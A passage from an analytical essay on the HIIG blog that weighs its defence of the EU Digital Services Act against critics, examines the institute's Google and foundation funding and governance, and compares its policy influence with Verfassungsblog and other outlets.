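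The two authors also concede more than their conclusion suggests. They write that platforms may restrict more content than the law requires because they fear sanctions or regulatory pressure, and that the boundary between risk management and "indirect state-driven steering of expectations" needs continued scrutiny. They therefore accept the mechanism the Republicans describe, though not the Republicans' account of its scale or purpose. This also undermines the authors' claim that overblocking is evidence of private power, since they attribute it partly to incentives the law creates.

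The blog says at one point that freedom of expression ends at disinformation as well as hate speech. This leaves it open to criticism, because false statements are often lawful in Europe, and the fear that officials will treat them as illegal is central to the American complaint.

Their better defence would be to point to the lack of evidence that the DSA has forced platforms to remove much lawful speech. None of the three fines punished a company for leaving lawful opinions online. According to Commission figures cited by the House Judiciary Democrats, platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their own terms. Orders from authorities account for less than 0.001% of removals.

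Those percentages don't rule out indirect pressure. If a platform tightens its terms to satisfy the Commission, it will later count the resulting removals as its own decisions. Ohnesorge found that platforms first check reported posts against their own rules, and that a post that breaks them disappears worldwide. A better test would be whether companies changed their rules after contact with officials. The House Judiciary Committee's Republicans allege in *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) that the Commission pressed platforms in more than 100 closed-door meetings and succeeded in changing their global rules. HIIG's July post appeared five months later but cites only the 2025 report.

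### Is the Commission enforcing the wrong rules?

Marc Bovermann, a doctoral researcher at a Max Planck Institute, objects to the fine on X for a different reason. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Symbolic Regulation* (2025), he argues that the Commission shouldn't enforce the DSA for now because it has no clear idea of what makes an online environment safe. The Commission considers X's blue checkmark deceptive because X sells it without verifying buyers' identities. Bovermann doubts that many people trust a stranger because of a checkmark. Fewer than 1% of X's users appear to have one, so a checkmark on a fake account in a friend's name might make people suspicious.

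He thinks the Commission damaged relations with the United States over the checkmark, a minor feature, while X's recommender system does far more to spread scams and disinformation. X could comply by dropping the checkmark in the EU, but that would not make anyone safer.

This is a good argument against the choice of case but not against all enforcement. Bovermann finds the violations on data access "much easier to justify" and calls better access a big improvement for researchers. He also wrote before the Commission had published its reasoning. Since then, it has turned to the kind of design he considers important, issuing preliminary findings over addictive design against TikTok in February 2026 and Meta in July. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. However, a post on Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the July findings largely strategic and symbolic, and their legal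 basis contestable.

### Did the platforms get the law they wanted?

In a working paper, Gerda Falkner challenges both the American critics and the blog's description of the DSA as a limit on platform power. She collected 664 policy demands from 280 articles in two specialist news services, covering 2019 to 2022. For each of the four most disputed questions, she ranked the options from strictest to weakest regulation and compared them with the final law.

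Falkner found that the EU chose the weakest option on three of the four questions. Platforms kept their exemption from liability for users' content. They have to respond to notices about illegal content, but have no fixed deadline. They have no direct duty to act on harmful but lawful content. On the fourth question, the tracking and profiling of users, the EU chose the second-weakest option by banning advertising based on the profiling of minors.

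Falkner's finding about harmful content contradicts the Republicans' claim that platforms must remove lawful speech. The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, which can put indirect pressure on them to remove such speech, but several governments failed to get the much stricter law they wanted. Falkner measures the DSA against what people demanded, but she agrees that it improved on the earlier rules, so her paper is compatible with the blog's view that the DSA gave users new rights.

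Falkner's ranking is a little harsh on the law. The DSA also bans advertising that profiles people by sensitive data such as religion or health, and requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option without profiling. She assumes that stricter content rules favour citizens, although citizens also have an interest in free speech. She counts the failure to introduce general monitoring as favouring platforms, but it also spares users from having all their posts checked.

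## How independent is the blog, and what influence does it have?

HIIG doesn't publish a separate budget for the blog, so the blog's independence depends on the institute's. Google, which is subject to both the AI Act and the DSA, was HIIG's main institutional funder for more than ten years.

### Who has paid for HIIG?

Google provided €4.5 million for the institute's first three years, as DW's *Google in Berlin* (2011) reported shortly before it opened. In September 2013, Google promised the same amount for 2014 to 2016. The agreement also included an option of €2.25 million, plus up to €2.25 million to match money from other sources until 2019, according to HIIG's *Institut für Internet und Gesellschaft sichert langfristige Finanzierung* (2013).

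By 2019 other funders covered about half of the budget. That May, HIIG's *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019) announced another €4.5 million from GFI, a non-profit subsidiary of Google. Jeanette Hofmann said this was GFI's final grant and would help HIIG set up an AI & Society Lab. Google's money therefore helped the institute develop its work on AI, which supplies many of the blog's posts. The three committed grants total €13.5 million, and the options could have raised this to €18 million.

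Google remained HIIG's main institutional funder until 2023. In October 2025 HIIG announced €4 million from three foundations: the Joachim Herz Stiftung, Stiftung Mercator and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Demokratie. At least two of these grants run for four years. If the third does too, the foundations together pay about €1 million a year, compared with Google's initial €1.5 million. HIIG also raises about €3 million a year in third-party funding, so most of its money is now for particular projects.

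HIIG's transparency report for 2024 describes the institute as privately funded but doesn't break down its income or name a main institutional funder. In the previous year's report, HIIG (2025) called GFI's funding "initial and ongoing". The 2024 report has only "initial", so Google's regular payments had probably ended. It is unclear how HIIG covered its core costs for the 21 months before the foundations' money arrived.

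The figures for 2025 are better. HIIG's *Research Report 2025* (2025) lists grants worth €2,407,709. The column is headed "Funding 2024", probably by mistake, because the list includes grants that began in October 2025. Public bodies, including federal ministries, the EU and a state university, account for about 42% of the total. Stiftung Mercator accounts for 33% and the VolkswagenStiftung, a research foundation, for 20%. The list may be incomplete, because it omits the Joachim Herz Stiftung, whose grant HIIG records as confirmed.

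Google isn't on the list either. HIIG's *Financing* page now puts it under "Initial funding" and Facebook under "Former Partners, Funders and Supporters", without specifying which of the three Facebook was.

### The objection to Google's money

Shortly after the institute opened, DW's *Internet research* (2011) asked whether Google was "stretching its tentacles" into supposedly independent research. Google had recently fought with German politicians over Street View, its street photography service, and many people saw the institute as an attempt to make amends. The planned subjects included internet regulation, data protection and net neutrality, so Google was paying for research on rules it might have to follow.

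A Google spokesman told DW that results critical of the company would be "okay", and Google (2011) promised on its blog not to interfere with the research. Ingolf Pernice, a founding director, said he would go back to European law if Google disliked his work. The Local reported that Jan-Hendrik Olbertz, then president of Humboldt University, also dismissed concerns about Google's influence, since companies often fund research on the understanding that they won't interfere.

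These replies deal with open interference, but later critics were more concerned about subtle effects. *How Google quietly funds Europe’s leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021), published in the *New Statesman*, put Google's payments to HIIG at almost €14 million. Researchers at several institutes with technology funding told the reporters they felt no outward pressure to go easy on their funders. But one anonymous academic said the companies try to "amplify the criticism they prefer", and the economist Tommaso Valletti said that funding can influence which questions researchers ask. Neither comment was specifically about HIIG.

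Google certainly had a motive. In *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, Kayser-Bril cites a leaked document from October 2020 in which the company planned to "increase pushback" against Thierry Breton's plans for the DSA. Google was still HIIG's main institutional funder at the time.

Kayser-Bril, who works for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also reports a complaint by Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor and prominent critic of Google. HIIG invited her to speak in 2019, and she said she learned only at the last minute that Google was a donor. If so, HIIG should have told her earlier. But the invitation is also evidence that Google's money didn't stop the institute from hosting its critics. The anonymous academic would probably answer that a company can easily tolerate a critical lecture.

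### What can the safeguards prevent?

HIIG's governing foundation is legally independent, and its main task is to supply the institute with money and ideas, according to the Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft's *About the foundation*. This structure prevents a donor from simply running the institute. In 2024 GFI had one of the seven seats on the foundation's supervisory board, whose members are not bound by instructions. However, GFI's representative was Sabine Frank, Google's director of government affairs and public policy for the German-speaking countries. She was still helping to supervise the foundation after Google had stopped being HIIG's main funder.

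The foundation is a weaker check on HIIG's own leaders. Schulz and Schildhauer, who make up the foundation's executive board, were both research directors of HIIG in 2024, and Preiß manages both organisations.

The scientific advisory board evaluates the research agenda. Its nine members in 2024 came from universities such as Princeton, Oxford and Hong Kong, and could notice if HIIG avoided an obvious subject such as search engines. But the board met only once that year, its role is advisory, and it isn't set up to check individual blog posts. One of the nine members, Olbertz, had defended the Google deal in 2011.

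Under HIIG's fundraising rules, which are part of every funding agreement, funders may not influence research or staffing, and HIIG publishes all results. Such rules are worth having, since Facebook, according to Kayser-Bril, kept the right to withhold money from an ethics institute in Munich if it disliked the staff. But the rules can't stop researchers from avoiding a topic because they want a grant renewed, and funders still choose which projects to support.

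Mercator is one of the new funders, and its grants in the 2025 list include €357,592 for the project on humans in the loop and €338,362 for a platform research network that has the same dates as the DSA Research Network. One foundation thus pays for much of the research behind the blog's posts on human oversight and the DSA. Mercator campaigns for a digital transformation based on fundamental rights, which is close to the blog's own defence of the DSA, though it has no business that the law regulates. Its funding gives readers a reason to check the blog for bias towards regulation as well as towards Google.

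### Did the money change what HIIG published?

No published study appears to establish how independent or influential the blog is. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, a critical report from March 2018, counted more than 240 papers from HIIG and noted that many were on issues important to Google's profits. An internet institute would write about those issues whoever funded it, and the count doesn't show whether the papers favoured Google.

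Comparing blog posts would be a better test. Researchers could collect every post since 2012 about Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, TikTok and X, remove the dates and authors' names, and ask independent readers to score how critical each one is. If funding mattered, posts from before the end of 2023 should be milder about Google than about the other companies, and the difference should shrink afterwards. Repeating this at an institute without Google funding would help separate the effect of the money from the effects of changes in the law or in Google's behaviour.

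The researchers would also have to count omissions. For example, Ohnesorge's study of transparency reports left out YouTube, which belongs to Google. She published it almost two years after Google stopped being the main funder, and she may have had a practical reason for leaving YouTube out, so this omission proves nothing on its own. A pattern of similar omissions over ten years would be much harder to explain.

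### How HIIG's ideas reach policymakers

The DSA Research Network connects HIIG with the Hans Bredow Institute and the DSA Observatory in Amsterdam. It meets twice a year with a "Circle of Friends" of regulators, academics and non-governmental organisations. The April 2026 meeting was held online and scheduled for 45 minutes, according to the DSA Research Network (2026). Participants discussed the Commission's timetable for the 2027 review of the DSA. The network wants to recommend reforms before that review, but its funding ends in December 2026. HIIG lists several blog posts among the network's publications, so regulators in the circle may well have seen them.

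Research for the authorities is a more direct route to influence. The German Digital Services Coordinator at the Bundesnetzagentur published a 2025 study by Ann-Kathrin Watolla, Matthias Kettemann and four colleagues on systemic risks, disinformation and democratic processes. The blog has also used ideas from the agency's studies, such as the overblocking proposal in Kettemann and Schulz's July 2026 post. In its 2025 report, HIIG thanks the agency in a list of partners and funders, which is relevant when a post recommends what the coordinators should do.

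HIIG's researchers have access to other officials too. In November 2025 Kettemann and Maurice Stenzel presented their proposed code of conduct for content moderation to a working group of the European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators cooperate. That month Schulz also advised the media committee of the Rhineland-Palatinate parliament, and he and Preiß joined other institutes for a talk with Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister.

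German judges and lawyers regularly use legal commentaries to interpret statutes, so a paragraph in the commentary Schulz and Kettemann worked on could affect a court case more than a whole blog post could.

The network scheduled a symposium on the first years of DSA enforcement for 3 and 4 December 2026 in Berlin. The invitation, HIIG's *Making EU Digital Law Work* (2026), is more critical of the law than the July post. It refers to fast-moving crises that "exposed the limits" of the DSA's risk-based approach. The symposium was well timed to influence the 2027 review, but it is too early to know whether it will.

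### Does anyone cite the blog?

All these routes depend on the researchers, and most of them would exist without the blog. HIIG says that the media repeatedly referred to its blog posts in 2025. Its selection of press coverage for that year has more than 40 entries, from outlets including *The Washington Post* and the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, but it mentions only the researchers or the institute, not specific blog posts. Many entries are interviews or quotations, which journalists could have obtained by contacting the researchers directly.

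The argument that the DSA isn't censorship was also public well before it appeared on the blog. Kettemann gave a talk called "DSA: Censorship or Not" in June 2025, and the network's press list includes a March 2026 item in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* headlined "Das ist keine Zensur!" ("That is not censorship!"). The blog post followed in July and gave readers a fuller version of the argument for free.

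There is no clear example of an official document or court decision that relies on a post, and no evidence that scholars outside HIIG cite the blog. Officials may still read it, since they rarely cite everything they read. The monthly newsletter on blog articles had 8,207 subscribers in 2025, a respectable number for a specialist publication. The institute's whole website had about 200,000 visits that year, but HIIG gives no separate figure for the blog.

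### How it compares with other outlets

Coverage of whether the DSA allows the Commission to make platforms change addictive features shows how HIIG's blog differs from similar outlets, such as Verfassungsblog. On HIIG's blog, Pothmann explains the general duties but leaves the current cases for later. Verfassungsblog published a post on the preliminary findings against TikTok within a month and one on those against Meta within four days. Another of its posts tries to turn "digital well-being" into a legal concept that regulators can measure. HIIG's explanation is easier for newcomers, but Verfassungsblog is more useful to lawyers who want to know whether the Commission is likely to win.

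The DSA Observatory, a project of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, is more of a meeting place for specialists. Its February 2026 conference had 270 participants, around 100 papers and a poster session on the DSA's risk-based approach. The papers give researchers far more detail than a blog post can, but few other people will read that many.

The Weizenbaum Institute, another Berlin centre for research on digital society, writes policy papers for decision-makers and supports longer academic work. For example, *Digital Decade*, a book edited by Gsenger and Sekwenz on the EU's role in digitalisation research, received money from the institute's open-access fund and the federal research ministry. A book takes much longer to produce than a blog post, so it is less useful for following a current case.

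HIIG's researchers work closely with two of these three organisations. According to its *The DSA and Platform Regulation Conference* (2026), the DSA Observatory receives Mercator money through the network it shares with HIIG, and funds from the Open Society Foundations and the Civitates initiative. The Weizenbaum Institute's *DigiMeet2025 Programme* (2025) lists Stenzel's talk on codes of conduct at a conference the institute organised with the Hans Bredow Institute and two others. If these organisations agree with a post on HIIG's blog, their support isn't fully independent. Verfassungsblog is more useful for finding disagreement. For instance, its post on digital well-being called the TikTok findings a possible "game-changer", while its post on Meta was sceptical.
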